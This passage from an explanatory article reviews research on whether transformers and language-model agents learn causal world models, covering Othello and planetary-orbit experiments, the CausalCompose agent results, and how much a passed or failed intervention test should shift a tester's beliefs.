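They also tested several networks on the board game Othello. Each network learned to predict moves and was then briefly trained on many small tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relies on the board position should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and usually different answers for different positions. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. Its preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time.

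Networks were more likely to confuse two positions if the same moves were legal in both. Predicting legal moves had not required them to tell such positions apart, much as the maze agents of Suau and colleagues did not need to remember the coloured signal.

The Othello transformer did learn something useful about the board, though what it learned was incomplete. When the new task was to identify which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an otherwise identical network that had not first learned to predict moves.

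Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with force values for 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor. The prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models had to infer this before they could apply a law they could certainly state. All three models date from 2025, so the test is weak evidence about current ones.

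### How the training setup changes what a network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the orbit transformer failed because of how its designers had set it up. They identified three obstacles and removed them in turn.

The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so it started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered the order of the bins only roughly. A network that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance. Using far fewer bins, or giving the network the coordinates as numbers, solved this problem.

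With numerical coordinates, small errors also built up as the network predicted one step after another, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to past positions during training trained the network to recover from such errors. Numerical coordinates then gave better predictions than bins.

Newton's law still didn't appear until Liu and colleagues limited how much of the past the network could see. They measured how well a simple linear formula could read off different quantities from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

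| Positions the network can see | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit so far and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With two, it can't fit an ellipse and has to calculate how the planet's motion changes from one moment to the next. For short time steps, the next position is approximately

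next position = 2 × (present position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the only quantity in this formula that the network doesn't receive directly, so it isn't surprising that the force appears inside the network. The sun's pull was the same in all of these simulations, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the masses varied too.

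The reply shows that a standard transformer can represent Newtonian force, and that the training setup determines whether it does. The reply doesn't show that the new network would pass the original test, because Liu and colleagues didn't train it on a new task to see whether it applied the force there. The designers also chose a limit of two positions because they already knew Newton's laws need only two.

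The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, so a tester who compared prediction errors would have preferred the network without Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would handle unfamiliar situations better. Changing the environment could test this. If something knocks a planet into a new orbit, most of its last 100 positions belong to the old ellipse, so a network that relies on them will predict the new orbit badly. A network that uses only the last two positions should recover almost at once.

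### Giving language-model agents a causal model

Instead of asking whether success reveals a causal model, a researcher can give an agent one and see whether it succeeds more often. Song and Cai did this in October 2026, in a paper for a 2027 conference. They used ALFWorld's household tasks and τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

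| What the agent receives | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Predictions based on recorded sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The true causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose, the full method | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

CausalCompose searches records for actions in one part of a system that lead to changes in another, such as a payment that allows a shipment. Before each action, it checks whether the necessary conditions hold and predicts the consequences. If it finds a problem, the language model has to revise its choice. After the action, CausalCompose compares the result with the prediction.

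The true causal graph alone gave mixed results. In ALFWorld, it helped agents complete one more task out of 134. In the airline tasks, agents with the true graph did worse than those with the sequence model. Song and Cai conclude that a correct causal structure helps only if the agent can act on it. In a separate test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal without changing the causal information raised the success rate of agents with the true graph from 45% to 75%.

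This comparison is only moderate evidence that causal knowledge produced the gains. CausalCompose also checks each action and gives feedback on it, which might help whatever model it used. Testing a sequence model with the same checks would separate the two effects, but the main results don't include one. The samples also look small. Many of the τ-bench percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 tasks. If so, the true graph's 19-point lead over the sequence model in the shop is a difference of four tasks. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

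### What a pass and a fail each justify

How much a result should change a tester's mind depends on how likely it was under each explanation:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result with the right causal structure) / (chance of the result with a shortcut)

The odds here are for the agent having learned the right structure rather than a particular shortcut. The table gives three invented cases. An agent with the right structure can still fail if it misreads the scene or plans badly.

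| Test | Right structure passes | Shortcut passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change breaks the shortcut | 75% | 10% | 7.5 | 0.28 |
| The agent trained on similar changes | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| The task is very hard to plan | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.89 |

A pass in the first case justifies a specific claim, such as "this agent's choice depends on the switch and not on the lamp". It is evidence against only the shortcuts that the change would break, and only for changes of about the size tested. It doesn't show that the agent has a causal model of the whole environment. To support that claim, a tester would need near-optimal scores under many different changes, including some that alter the best behaviour and some that combine several interventions.

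Many testers conclude too much from a failed test. Even if the task was fair and the agent was pursuing the intended goal, failure shows only that the agent's model was wrong or that the agent used it badly. The tester needs further controls to tell which.

The theorem gives a reason to keep testing an agent that has passed. Where the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under at least one change. The theorem doesn't identify that change, and a benchmark with only a few changes may not include it.
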